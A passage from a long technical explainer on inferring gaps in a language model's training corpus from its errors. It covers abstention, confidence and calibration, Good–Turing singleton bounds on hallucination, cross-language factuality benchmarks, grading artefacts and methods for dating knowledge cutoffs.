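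Letting a model decline to answer can reveal more of its uncertainty than asking it for a percentage. Zong and colleagues told models that "I don't know" would earn 0.4 points, against 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and gave them five principles about truthfulness and evidence. GPT-4o mini then declined 72 percent of the questions about rare facts that it would have got wrong, and 15 percent of those it would have got right. But Badhe and colleagues point out that post-training can also teach a model to hedge on obscure questions in general, so declining a question may not mean that the model had little data on it.

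The drop in accuracy can be much steeper in specialist subjects. Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *One Score, Two Decisions*, gave models the symptoms of real patients and asked for a ranked list of diagnoses. Seven of the eight small open models put the right disease first in 33 to 41 percent of the less rare cases (the eighth managed 7 percent), but none exceeded 4.6 percent on ultra-rare diseases. The much larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell from 48 to 19 percent, or from 50 to 22 percent when it reasoned first. The small models' stated confidence stayed far too high, though in one of them, a Qwen model with 32 billion weights, it still ranked right answers above wrong ones very well (AUROC 0.90).

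The difference in accuracy may not come from the corpus, because Jiang and colleagues define a rare disease by how many people have it, not by how often a corpus mentions it. When they compared diseases that a corpus mentioned about equally often, the difference hardly changed, though they had too few matched pairs to rule out the corpus as the cause. The ultra-rare cases were not impossible to diagnose from the symptoms, since a simple program that matches symptoms to published disease profiles did almost as well on them (26 percent) as on less rare diseases (31 percent).

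In some tests, confidence does not fall at all. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (Abdallah, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 open models on multiple-choice questions and sorted the answers by the popularity of the option chosen. Average confidence stayed between 0.54 and 0.59, while accuracy fell from 0.45 for the least popular options to 0.03 for the most popular. Much of that fall comes from the design, since several versions of the test surround an obscure right answer with famous wrong ones, but the flat confidence is still informative. On questions that five of the models had answered correctly without any options, they chose the right option only 52 percent of the time once the famous alternatives appeared. A model can therefore be confidently wrong about a fact it had stored.

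Ni and colleagues found a similar pattern in free-form answers from older models, such as Llama 3 and GPT-3.5. Between 40 and 70 percent of GPT-3.5's wrong answers named someone or something more popular than the right answer. On questions about films and songs, the models also tended to be more confident in wrong answers that often appeared alongside the question's subject in Wikipedia. For instance, a film's producer may appear beside its title more often than its director does, and the model then names the producer with high confidence. Across the models, average confidence in wrong answers was 0.765. So when a corpus contains little about the right answer, a model's confidence may reflect how much the corpus contains about a wrong one.

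This suggests asking about facts that have many equally plausible answers, such as dates. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times and got three different wrong dates. The teacher in Brittany could ask in ten separate conversations what year her novel appeared. If the answers vary, the model probably hasn't learned the right year. Agreement is weaker evidence that it has, because post-training can make a model repeat the same guess.

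NanoKnow's labels for nanochat could be used to test directly whether low confidence distinguishes facts missing from the corpus from facts that were present but not learned. The test would compare the model's confidence in its wrong answers when the corpus contained the right answer and when it didn't. If the two distributions were the same, confidence would provide no information about the corpus beyond the error itself.

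### Facts that the corpus mentions once

The theorem about base models starts from an estimate that I. J. Good published in 1953. *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) recounts that it came out of work with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre. Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 statements of someone's birthday, and 200 of them are about people whose birthday it gives only once. The Good–Turing estimate gives the next such statement from the same sources a 200 ÷ 1,000 = 20 percent chance of being about someone whose birthday the corpus never gave.

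This 20 percent is the singleton rate, which is a share of statements, not of people. If the other 800 statements concern 100 famous people, two thirds of the people in the corpus are singletons, but the singleton rate is still 20 percent.

The estimate works because the number of people seen exactly once indicates how likely the next statement is to concern someone new. Suppose one person accounts for a share *p* of all birthday statements. The probability that this person appears exactly once in *N* statements is *N* × *p* × (1 − *p*)^(*N*−1). Adding this up over everyone and dividing by *N* gives the expected singleton rate, Σ *p* × (1 − *p*)^(*N*−1). This is also the probability that the *N*th statement concerns someone who did not appear in the first *N* − 1.

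Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, derived a minimum error rate for base models on arbitrary facts, which a model can't work out from the rest of the text. If a person's birthday is missing from the training data, the model has no way to choose among 365 dates. It could avoid the error by saying that it doesn't know, but text like its corpus would usually give a date there. A calibrated base model therefore usually gives one too, and it is almost always wrong.

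The original theorem covered text that a model writes without a prompt. Kalai and colleagues extended it to questions and to answers of "I don't know". Under their assumptions, with a probability of at least 99 percent,

error rate ≥ *s* − 2 ÷ *E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*) ÷ √*N* − *δ*

Here *s* is the singleton rate, *E* is the number of plausible wrong answers (364 for a birthday) and *N* is the number of training statements. The last term, *δ*, measures miscalibration by comparing how often answers that the model gives a probability above 1 ÷ *E* appear in real text and in the model's own text. Pretraining should keep *δ* small, because if the model gave these answers too much or too little probability overall, rescaling their probabilities would lower its average penalty.

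So if 20 percent of birthday statements are singletons, we should expect a base model to get at least roughly 20 percent of birthdays wrong. The exact minimum depends on *N*. Before subtracting *δ*, it is about 18 percent with 100 million statements and about 8 percent with one million. With 10,000, the formula gives no useful minimum. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated model can achieve an error rate close to *s*, so the minimum can't be much higher in general, though real models may do far worse.

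Collecting more text lowers the singleton rate only slowly. Cao and colleagues show that when the item of rank *r* has a frequency proportional to 1 ÷ *r*^α, the singleton rate shrinks in proportion to *N*^(1/α − 1). They measured an α of 1.114 for the words in a collection of stories, which means that ten times as much text lowers the rate by only about a fifth. Facts may not follow the same curve as words, but if they do, many of them will appear only once even in an enormous corpus.

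Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship in controlled simulations and found that the error rate rose roughly in line with the singleton rate. When they gave extra weight to about 6 percent of the training examples, miscalibration increased and errors fell, in some cases by half. This fits the theorem, in which a large *δ* allows a lower error rate.

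The theorem applies to only some of a model's errors. Kalai and Vempala argue that a base model isn't statistically forced to hallucinate about facts that appear more than once in its training data, such as the titles of books and articles, which catalogues and indexes repeat. If several library websites list the Breton novel, the theorem doesn't explain why a model gets its year of publication wrong. The model's limited storage would be a better explanation.

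### From the error rate back to the corpus

Someone who has the corpus can use the theorem forwards and predict errors from a simple count, as *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) notes, provided that the model is well calibrated. An outsider has to run it backwards. Rearranging the formula puts the singleton rate at no more than the error rate, plus *δ* and the two smaller terms. If a base model gets 30 percent of birthdays wrong and its corpus had 100 million birthday statements, the singleton rate is at most about 32 percent plus *δ*. This depends on several assumptions:

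- The facts are arbitrary, and every possible answer is equally plausible.
- The corpus states each fact correctly and always in the same form.
- The test asks about people in proportion to how often such text mentions them.
- The model has had no post-training, and *δ* is small.
- The corpus contains many millions of statements of this kind.

An outsider can check few of these assumptions. Kalai and colleagues describe *δ* as easy to estimate, but their method needs samples of the training text to compare with the model's text. The third assumption fails for most benchmarks because their designers choose the questions for other reasons.

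Even if all the assumptions hold, the result is only an upper bound on the singleton rate, because other causes of error, such as a model that is too weak for the task, raise the error rate without adding singletons. For example, a model trained on a corpus with a singleton rate of 2 percent could still get 30 percent of birthdays wrong.

The model's error rate gives a simpler upper limit on the share of missing facts, one that doesn't depend on calibration. A model that never saw a birthday will guess it correctly about once in 365 attempts. So if a model without a search tool gives the right date for 70 percent of the people in a test, its corpus lacked the birthdays of at most about 30 percent of them. This also works for post-trained models if the investigator counts "I don't know" as a wrong answer. But the limit can be far above the actual share. The nanochat model d32 got about 87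 percent of its questions wrong, while the search of its corpus put the share of missing answers at 34 percent.

### When a model is not calibrated

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that a model can't avoid confabulation just by giving up calibration. They define a model's innovation rate as the probability it gives to statements that were not in its corpus. In Kalai and Vempala's original setting, a calibrated model whose corpus is incomplete has to innovate. Das and Srivastava prove that any model that innovates, calibrated or not, will with high probability also produce falsehoods.

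The reason is that false statements vastly outnumber true ones. If at most *K* statements are true and *U* statements are absent from the corpus, the expected share of innovation that is false is at least 1 − *K* ÷ *U*, which is close to 1. This assumes that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. Real models can do better, for instance by working out sums they have never seen.

Kalai and Vempala connect the errors of a calibrated model to missing text. A post-trained model's errors are more directly connected to how often it goes beyond its corpus, which its developer can change without adding or removing any text. Two assistants built on the same base model could therefore have very different error rates. Das and Srivastava derive a new link to missing text, but it divides the missing share by *K* + 1, so with a million true statements the minimum it gives is practically zero.

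There is little experimental evidence. Das and Srivastava trained very simple models that predict each word from the few words before it, using 2,350 customer reviews. The share of new sentences closely tracked the share that judges rejected, but the judges decided whether each text could be a review, not whether it was true.

### Estimating what a model could still produce

Good–Turing estimates can also start from a model's output. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, present KnowSum, which estimates how many items of some kind a model could name, including those it has not named yet. It has five steps:

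1. Ask the model for the same kind of list many times, such as 20 mathematical theorems.
2. Discard any item that does not appear in an outside reference source.
3. Merge different names for the same item.
4. Count how many items came up once, twice, three times and so on.
5. Use these counts to estimate how many new items further questioning would produce.

The last step extends Good's idea. If *n*₁ items came up once, *n*₂ twice and *n*₃ three times, then *t* times as many further questions should produce about

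*t* × *n*₁ − *t*² × *n*₂ + *t*³ × *n*₃ − …

new items. For *t* = 1, this is just *n*₁ − *n*₂ + *n*₃ and so on. Li and colleagues set *t* to 100, where the raw formula swings wildly because it multiplies *n*₂ by 10,000 and *n*₃ by a million. They therefore use a smoothed version that keeps only the first *k* terms and multiplies the term for items seen *s* times by the probability of at least *s* successes in *k* trials, each with a 1 ÷ (*t* + 1) chance of success. With *k* = 10, an item seen once adds about 9.5 to the estimate instead of 100.

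They asked for 30,000 lists of 20 theorems and checked the names against Wikipedia and two mathematical reference sites. GPT-4o named 702 valid theorems, and KnowSum estimated its total at 1,189. They also asked for 3,000 lists of 50 diseases and checked them against a medical catalogue of 11,872 diseases. Llama 3 with 70 billion weights named 1,777, with an estimated total of 7,564.

Some of the estimates can't be right. For one Mistral model, KnowSum estimates 1,723 diseases of particular parts of the body but only 1,276 diseases of every kind, although the second group includes the first. For DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, it also estimates more theorems than mathematical concepts of all kinds. Extrapolating to 100 times as many answers is evidently very uncertain. The formula also assumes that the items in a list are independent draws, which they aren't, because a model tends not to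 repeat itself within a list.

The totals are also an unreliable measure of knowledge. A Llama 3 model with only 3 billion weights gets a higher estimate for theorems (1,331) than GPT-4o does, probably because its lists were more varied and not because it stored more theorems. KnowSum measures what a model tends to list in response to a particular prompt, and post-training can narrow that range without removing any knowledge.

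KnowSum can't yet measure what a corpus lacks. If its estimate for the larger Llama model were exactly right, about 4,300 diseases in the catalogue would remain uncounted, but the method can't identify them. The model might answer a direct question about many of them correctly, and others may have been in the corpus without the model learning them.

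## What do invented answers in low-resource languages show?

A model may invent an answer in a low-resource language (one with little digital text compared with English) because its training corpus lacked the fact, or because the corpus had the fact in English but too little text in the other language for the model to use it there. Asking the same question in English often shows which is more likely. On obscure local facts, models usually fail in English too. Confabulation rates alone are much weaker evidence, because the tools that count them are less reliable in low-resource languages.

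### Asking in two languages

An investigator asks each question in English and in the language under study. Some questions concern local subjects and others concern subjects known internationally. Each has one of four outcomes:

- Right in both. Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, asked a Llama model with 70 billion weights for the capital of Irion County, Texas. It answered "Mertzon", correctly, in English and German.
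- Right in English only. In Hindi the same model answered "Albemarle", and in Bengali "Harbor Beach". It had learned the fact but couldn't produce it in these languages.
- Right in the other language only. Aggarwal, Tanmay and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry*, found that several models placed the artist Rashed Al Shashai in Saudi Arabia when asked in Arabic, but not when asked in English.
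- Wrong in both. Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues (2026), in *NaijaFacts*, give Nigeria's fertility rate in 2023 as an example of a figure that a model may have learned in no language at all.

The international questions serve as a control. If a model fails on both local and international questions in Hindi but answers both well in English, the problem is its Hindi. If it answers the international questions well in Hindi but fails on local ones in both languages, it probably lacks the local facts. Even then, the corpus may have contained them, since a model can store a fact and fail to recall it in any language.

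The third outcome can be misleading. Aggarwal and colleagues asked which country people and places belonged to. Llama 3 8B got 5 percent of the questions wrong when the answer was the country associated with the question's language, and 26 percent wrong otherwise. But always guessing that country would have been enough to get every question in the first group right. The teacher in Brittany should therefore ask for something the language doesn't hint at, such as the year her novel appeared. She should ask in French as well as in English.

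### How often the answers agree

For *MultiLoKo*, Hupkes and Bogoychev (2025) had native speakers write 500 questions of local interest in each of 31 languages and commissioned English translations. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the best of their 11 models, answered 34 percent correctly in the local language and about 6 percentage points fewer in English. Of the questions it got right in at least one of the two languages, it got only 46 percent right in both.

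These averages imply, roughly, that the model answered 20 percent of questions correctly in both languages, 15 percent only in the local language, 9 percent only in English, and the rest in neither. So an English-only test would have missed about a third of the local facts the model could produce.

Some languages showed the opposite pattern. The Bengali questions were among the hardest in Bengali but among the easiest in English translation, which suggests that the models had learned the facts but were weak in Bengali.

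Hupkes and Bogoychev caution that agreement between languages doesn't prove that a model transfers facts from one to the other, because its corpus may have stated them in both. *ECLeKTic* (Goldman, Shaham and Malkin, 2025) reduced this problem by asking about subjects that had a Wikipedia article in only one of the 12 languages tested. Leading models struggled to answer in the other 11, even when they answered well in the language of the article. A corpus could therefore contain a Breton page about the novel even if the model fails to answer questions about it in English.

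### Nigerian statistics in five languages

Afolabi and colleagues varied both the language of the questions and the country they were about. Native speakers wrote 100 questions in Yorùbá, Igbo, Hausa and Nigerian Pidgin about population and health statistics, and translated them into English. The researchers asked each question about Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States. The table gives the average accuracy of eight models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5.

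| Country | Asked in English | Asked in Yorùbá | Share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50.2% | 26.6% | 47% |
| United Kingdom | 49.2% | 27.5% | 44% |
| Nigeria | 20.1% | 11.2% | 44% |

In English, accuracy is about 30 points lower on questions about Nigeria than on questions about the other two countries. Asking about Nigeria in Yorùbá instead of English lowers it by 9 more points. Afolabi and colleagues conclude that missing knowledge matters more than language, and that language lowers accuracy most where a model knows more. But the proportional drop from using Yorùbá is about the same for all three countries, a little under half. So on average, the knowledge and language gaps seem to act separately, and Yorùbá gives no special access to Nigerian facts.

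The averages hide large differences between models. On the Nigerian questions, Claude Opus 5 fell only from 28 percent in English to 24 percent in Yorùbá, while Qwen3 fell from 18 to 5 percent.

The researchers also asked the questions in the Nigerian languages but let the models answer in English. Accuracy changed by less than 2 points in each language, so writing the answer in those languages was not the obstacle. When asked in English, the models knew some of the Nigerian facts they missed in Yorùbá, so the researchers go too far in inferring that a model which fails on such a fact in Yorùbá doesn't know it. The models may have misread the Yorùbá question, or understood it but failed to recall a fact learned in English.

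The low English scores also don't show that the corpus lacked the statistics. Of the 100 Nigerian answers, 81 come from one survey report. Afolabi and colleagues suspect that the problem is the data's format, since such figures appear in PDF tables and corpora are mostly running prose. Across all 54 African countries, Claude Opus 5 answered 96 percent of their questions about culture and 98 percent about politics, but only 26 percent about statistics.

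The comparison between countries isn't perfectly even either. An AI research assistant looked up the British and American answers, and the question writers then checked them. This may have favoured figures that are easy to find online.

### When the answer is in front of the model

An investigator can test a model's command of a language separately from its knowledge of facts by supplying a passage that contains the answer. Thoresen and Smart (2026) do this with the MultiWikiQHalluA benchmark in *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*. They started from Wikipedia passages with questions and correct answers, and had GPT-5-mini rewrite the answers to include plausible errors, producing synthetic data for 215 languages. They used the data to train classifiers for 30 European languages that mark each unsupported token in an answer, and then evaluated five models in four languages. The table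 shows the share of answers with at least one marked token.

| Model | English | German | Danish | Icelandic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion weights | 7% | 17% | 52% | 60% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 2% | 4% | 12% | 26% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 3% | 6% | 13% | 27% |
| Cogito (Qwen), 32 billion | 1% | 6% | 9% | 18% |
| Cogito (Llama), 70 billion | 3% | 6% | 8% | 19% |

These errors suggest that the models, especially the smallest, handle Icelandic badly. They are not evidence of facts missing from the training corpus, because every passage contained the answer. The Icelandic figures may be too high, since Thoresen and Smart warn that their classifiers may produce more false positives in languages with less text.

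Stronger models may no longer have this difficulty, at least in larger languages. In *Where's Waldo?*, Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models a Wikipedia article in French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean or Bengali that contained a recent fact, along with an English article that lacked it. The five strongest models, including GPT-5.5, did about equally well whether the question was in English or in the language of the article with the fact. Three open models with 8 billion weights did 12 to 18 points worse when the question was in English.

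The teacher can run a similar check by pasting in a Breton paragraph about another book and asking about it in Breton. If the model answers correctly, a lack of Breton probably doesn't explain why it failed on the novel.

### Does the rate track the amount of text?

If scarce text caused most confabulations, languages with less text should have higher rates. Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?*, found no such relationship. GPT-4 wrote 51,133 questions from Wikipedia articles in 30 languages, 11 open models with 2 to 9 billion weights answered at length, and a detector compared each answer with the article. To correct for the detector's mistakes, the researchers estimated

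rate = (precision × flagged tokens) ÷ (recall × all tokens)

Precision is the share of flagged tokens that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong tokens that the detector flags. Averaged across languages, the models' hallucination rates ranged from 7 to 12 percent. Sindhi, with about 18,000 Wikipedia articles, had the lowest rate (5.8 percent), and Hebrew had the highest (16.8 percent). The rate was unrelated to a language's share of Common Crawl or the size of its Wikipedia.

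This is weak evidence that scarcity does no harm. The researchers trained the detector on examples machine-translated from English. For 25 of the languages, they estimated its precision and recall only on errors that GPT-4 had planted, which may be easier to catch than natural ones. If the detector flags 10 percent of tokens and its precision and recall are both estimated at 0.8, the formula gives an error rate of 10 percent. But if its recall on natural errors is 0.4, the true rate is 20 percent. A detector that misses many errors in Sindhi would therefore make models look reliable in that language. For the five languages where people had also labelled errors, the estimates based on human labels agreed well with those based on planted errors, but all five languages are well-resourced.

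The questions also differed between languages, because each set came from that language's own Wikipedia. *Multilingual Hallucination Gaps in Large Language Models* (Chataigner, Taïk and Farnadi, 2024), an earlier study of biographies in 19 languages, did find differences between high- and low-resource languages. Matched questions, like those about Nigeria, are a better guide to what a corpus lacks than either study's rates.

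### Confidence across languages

A model's confidence is a poorer guide to its errors outside English. In *Beyond the Final Layer*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave eight model families multiple-choice questions in more than 100 languages. In a set of 15 languages, Llama 3's calibration error (ECE) was 4.6 percent in English and averaged 23.1 percent in the others. Its confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones less well, with AUROC falling from 0.80 to 0.64.

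Outside English, Llama 3 was mostly underconfident, so low confidence in a language like Hindi doesn't necessarily mean that the model lacks the facts. Aya, a model built for many languages, was overconfident in all of them, including English.

The amount of text does seem to matter. In a second test of 122 languages, Llama 3's AUROC tended to be higher for languages with a larger share of Common Crawl (rank correlation 0.66). The average ECE gap between English and other languages was also smaller for Qwen3 (1.6 points), whose corpus covered 119 languages, than for Qwen2.5 (5.5 points), whose corpus covered 29.

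But calibration error can be misleading for a single language, because a model can score well by guessing with suitably low confidence. Llama 3's ECE in Yorùbá was only 8.2 percent, lower than in French. Yet it answered 27 percent of the Yorùbá questions correctly, barely above the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options, and its AUROC was 0.58.

Poor calibration also has causes other than missing text. Zhou and colleagues measured the model's confidence at each of its layers, the successive stages of its computation. Calibration was best at the last layer for English, but somewhat earlier for nearly all other languages. They suggest that English-centred training shapes the last layer at the expense of other languages.

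The difference also appears among fairly well-resourced languages. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) compared seven of them. Models were better calibrated in English than in every other language except French, where the difference was not statistically significant. Language still mattered after the researchers accounted for accuracy.

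In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), 18 percent of GPT-4o's firmly worded answers in Mandarin were wrong, compared with 11 percent in English. But such wording is hard to compare across languages. Terranova and colleagues found that Japanese speakers took expressions of high certainty to mean less confidence than speakers of the other six languages did.

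Signals inside the model degrade less in these languages. Datta and colleagues trained small classifiers to predict from a model's internal activity whether its answer was wrong. On questions about capitals, four models averaged 77 percent accuracy in English, and their accuracy fell by 58 percent in Hindi, 64 percent in Bengali and 66 percent in Urdu. The classifiers' AUROC fell by only 6 to 11 percent from an English average of 0.79. Those percentages understate the classifiers' loss, because an AUROC of 0.5 is chance. A fall from 0.79 to 0.71 removes more than a quarter of a classifier's advantage over guessing, which is still a much smaller loss than the models' own.

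The classifiers needed labelled examples in the language itself. When the researchers trained one kind of classifier only on English, its AUROC in the three South Asian languages fell to between about 0.52 and 0.56, barely better than guessing. An investigator who uses a classifier trained on English to test answers in Breton could easily mistake the classifier's failure for a change in the model.

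### Scarce text and bad text

When text in a language is scarce, a model often writes it badly enough that a reader can tell. A large amount of poor text can hide a lack of good text. Many websites translate English pages automatically, and in a small language these pages may make up much of what a crawler finds. Small Wikipedias also have few editors to catch mistakes. In 2020, readers discovered that an American teenager who didn't speak Scots had written much of the Scots Wikipedia.

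Machine translation can turn a true statement into a fluent false one. When Datta and colleagues tested translation programs, some rendered the company name Future Shop in Hindi as "shop of the future", and Spectre as "ghosts". A model pretrained on a page with such an error learns both the Hindi grammar and the wrong name. Training on more of these pages could make the model's writing smoother while giving it more false statements to repeat.

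N-ATLaS, a model adapted to Nigerian languages, shows that a model can be more fluent in one language than another without knowing more in it. Its developers used about 200,000 training examples each for Igbo, Hausa and Yorùbá, and their human reviewers rated its Igbo above its Yorùbá. When Afolabi and colleagues asked it their 100 questions about Nigeria, it answered 6 correctly in Igbo, 8 in Yorùbá and 12 in Hausa. These numbers are small, and they don't show that bad text was the cause. A researcher could test that by pretraining two small models on equal amounts of Breton, one on human writing and one on machine translation, and comparing their errors.

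Wrong answers offer some clues to people who can't see the corpus. A false answer that a model keeps repeating may come from bad text, especially if other developers' models give it too, since they may have trained on the same pages. An error that makes sense once translated back into English, like "shop of the future", suggests that the model trained on machine-translated text, although it could also have made the mistake itself.

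Bad text can also make the grading wrong. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues used only Wikipedia articles with at least 2,000 characters and a minimum level of collaborative editing. But their method still treats each article as true, so if a model repeats an error from the article, the detector will probably count it as correct.

### How tokens and graders distort the comparison

Tokenization makes models look less certain in some languages than in others. If a name takes two tokens in English and eight in Urdu, and a model gives each token a probability of 0.9, the whole name has a probability of 0.81 in English and 0.43 in Urdu. Datta and colleagues found that accuracy was lower in languages that the tokenizer splits into more pieces. This may be partly because those languages also have less training text.

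Longer token sequences also give a detector more chances to raise a false alarm. If it wrongly flags 1 percent of correct tokens, independently of each other, it will flag 18 percent of correct 20-token answers and 33 percent of correct 40-token answers. This could explain some of the difference between English and Icelandic in MultiWikiQHalluA.

Grading by exact wording causes other errors. In MultiLoKo, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored under 5 percent on the English questions because the grading program couldn't parse its answers, which made it appear to do 24 points better in local languages. Datta and colleagues counted an answer as right if it contained the expected name. They checked this rule by hand and found it correct in over 95 percent of cases in English but only a little over 88 percent in other languages. Errors that large could explain a difference of a few points, but they can't explain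 accuracy falling by more than half.

The way researchers translate the questions also affects the results, and not always in the same direction. Hupkes and Bogoychev found that Google Translate versions lowered every model's average score by 2 to 34 percent relative to human translations. In *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026), test items were easier when a language model had translated them than when a person had.

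Two automatic graders can give very different scores to the same answers. Das, Hasan and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Hallucination in Conversations for Low Resource Languages*, scored GPT-4o's replies in everyday conversations with two programs that check whether a text is consistent with a reference. One gave 99.9 out of 100 in both Hindi and Mandarin, while the other gave 8.1 in Hindi and 93.6 in Mandarin. Only people who read both languages could tell whether the 8.1 reflects worse replies in Hindi or a grader that doesn't work properly on Hindi text.

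## How can a knowledge cutoff be measured from outside?

Every corpus has a gap at the end, because its developer had to stop collecting text. An outsider can often find the month when a model's knowledge of the news drops off. But that month may come well before the end of the corpus, and a model can seem unaware of an event it knows about. The cutoff can matter even for a Breton novel from the 1920s. If a library first put the text online in 2025, a model whose data ends in 2024 can't have read it there.

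### Three dates for one model

The reported cutoff is the date the developer publishes. The self-stated cutoff is the date the model outputs when a user asks for its cutoff. The effective cutoff is the date after which the model's knowledge of a subject declines, and it can differ between subjects.

Reported cutoff dates are incomplete. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, lists dates as recent as June 2026 for Anthropic's current models, but found none for DeepSeek, Qwen, Z.ai or Moonshot. A single date may also be insufficient because different stages of training can have different cutoffs. Nemotron 3 Ultra's pretraining data runs to September 2025 and its post-training data to May 2026.

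Anthropic's *Models overview* gives each model a "training data cutoff" and a "reliable knowledge cutoff". The model's knowledge is most extensive up to the second date, which is the same as the first or earlier. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a training data cutoff of July 2025 and a reliable knowledge cutoff of January 2025. The gap varies between models. A later version of the page lists two models with training data up to January 2026, one with reliable knowledge up to the same month and the other only up to August 2025.

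The dates that models give when asked are weak evidence about their pretraining. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) examined which year a model gives as the current one, a closely related question. Ai2's OLMo 2 models had pretraining data up to 2023, but before post-training their answers varied with the wording of the prompt and averaged between 2011 and 2016. After the first step of post-training they always answered 2023, which was also the most common year in the post-training data. When the researchers put a different year in the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message), the model adopted it for 94.6 percent of the 351 years they tried.

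### Comparing versions of the same page

The term "effective cutoff" comes from Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*. Their method uses documents that change over time:

1. Collect dated versions of the same documents. They took about 5,000 of Wikipedia's most edited articles, with one version for each month from April 2016 to April 2023.
2. Run the first 512 tokens of each version through the model and compute the perplexity, which is *e* raised to the average penalty per token. A model that gave every token a probability of 0.1 would have a perplexity of 10. Lower values mean better predictions.
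3. For each month, drop the highest and lowest 2.5 percent of the results and average the rest.
4. Find the month with the lowest average. This is the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

The method compares versions of the same articles from different months, so differences in perplexity mostly reflect which wording the model has seen. It requires token probabilities, but it gave consistent dates with as few as 100 articles.

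Pythia and two other model families, all trained on the Pile, best predicted Wikipedia versions from March 2020, the date of the Pile's copy of Wikipedia. RedPajama, another open-corpus model, was trained on a copy from March 2023 but best predicted versions from mid-2019. Cheng and colleagues searched the public corpora and found two causes for such mismatches.

New web crawls contain a lot of old text. Many sites copy Wikipedia articles and never update them, so a crawl from 2023 includes versions that go back to 2016. More than 80 percent of the Wikipedia articles in RedPajama's corpus matched versions from before 2023. Falcon RW's training data excluded Wikipedia's own site, but the model still had an effective cutoff for Wikipedia of around January 2020 because the data included copies from other sites.

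The other is that deduplication, the removal of repeated documents, often fails. It can miss copies that differ only in spacing or citation numbers, so old versions accumulate while the official new copy appears once. The Pile includes its copy of Wikipedia three times by design. A version of Pythia trained without those repeats had an earlier effective cutoff, which is good evidence that the number of copies matters.

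An effective cutoff of 2019 therefore doesn't show that later text was missing. RedPajama's corpus contained the 2023 articles, but older versions outnumbered them.

### Dating a model by its verbs

van Adrichem and colleagues instead gave base models the words "In 2019 there", with the year varied, and compared the probabilities of "was" and "were" with those of "is", "are" and "will". The first year for which the present and future forms were more probable than the past forms served as the model's implied current year. Across 13 base models, it differed from the end of the pretraining data by an average of 0.85 years, compared with 2.71 years for the Wikipedia method.

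The comparison is a little unfair to Cheng and colleagues, who wanted to know which version of a resource dominates, not when the whole corpus ends. The verb test gives a single date for the entire model, so it can't show that the model's knowledge of tax law ends earlier than its knowledge of sports news. The test is also coarse. Adding months to the prompt produced a cutoff of January 2029 for one OLMo 2 model.

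The implied year is hard to disguise. Changing the year in the system prompt shifted the implied year to match in only 1.7 percent of cases. Further pretraining can shift it, however. In both OLMo 2 models, the implied year rose by two when training switched from general web text to a smaller, curated collection.

### Asking about the news

Someone who can see only a model's answers can estimate its cutoff by asking about dated events. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) used 1,713 questions about news from January 2021 to October 2025, about seven a week. A language model drafted some 8,400 questions from news articles, and the researchers kept only those whose answers would have been hard to predict, such as the date of the actor Adan Canto's death. Another model call scored each of the tested model's answers from 0 to 2 against the correct one, and these scores agreed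 well with two human annotators' scores. A standard algorithm then searched for dates at which the average score changed.

To illustrate such a search with invented numbers, suppose a model answers 80, 76, 84, 80, 60, 20, 12 and 8 percent of questions correctly for the months from January to August. For each possible break, we average the scores on each side separately, then add up the squared differences between each month's score and the average for its side.

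| Break after | Average before | Average after | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| No break | 52.5 | – | 7,790 |
| March | 80 | 36 | 4,160 |
| April | 80 | 25 | 1,740 |
| May | 76 | 13.3 | 427 |
| June | 66.7 | 10 | 2,973 |

The best single break is at the end of May. Adding a second break after April would reduce the sum from 427 to 107, because May would then be its own group. Since extra breaks never make the fit worse, the algorithm adds a penalty for each one. With a penalty of 500, one break gives a lower total than two (927 against 1,107), but with a penalty of 200, two breaks give the lower total (507 against 627). The number of breaks therefore depends partly on the penalty the investigator chooses.

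Pęzik and colleagues' results show how far the three kinds of date can diverge:

| Model | Developer's date | Model's own date | Measured breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | June 2024 | September 2021 or 2023 | June 2024 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | None | July 2024 | July 2024 |
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | Late 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
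| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |

The methods can also give different cutoffs for a single model. Meta reports a December 2023 cutoff for Llama 3.1 8B. News questions give March 2023 and the verb test gives April 2023, but Wikipedia versions give May 2019.

### What two breaks may mean

Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 points before February 2023, 0.93 between its two breaks and 0.05 after the second. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that its initial pretraining data may have ended in early 2023, and that later training added a limited amount of newer text. Monthly scores on their leaderboard offer some support. Sonnet 4's score fell to 0.54 for April 2024 but recovered to 1.21 for November 2024, as one might expect if Anthropic had added recent text.

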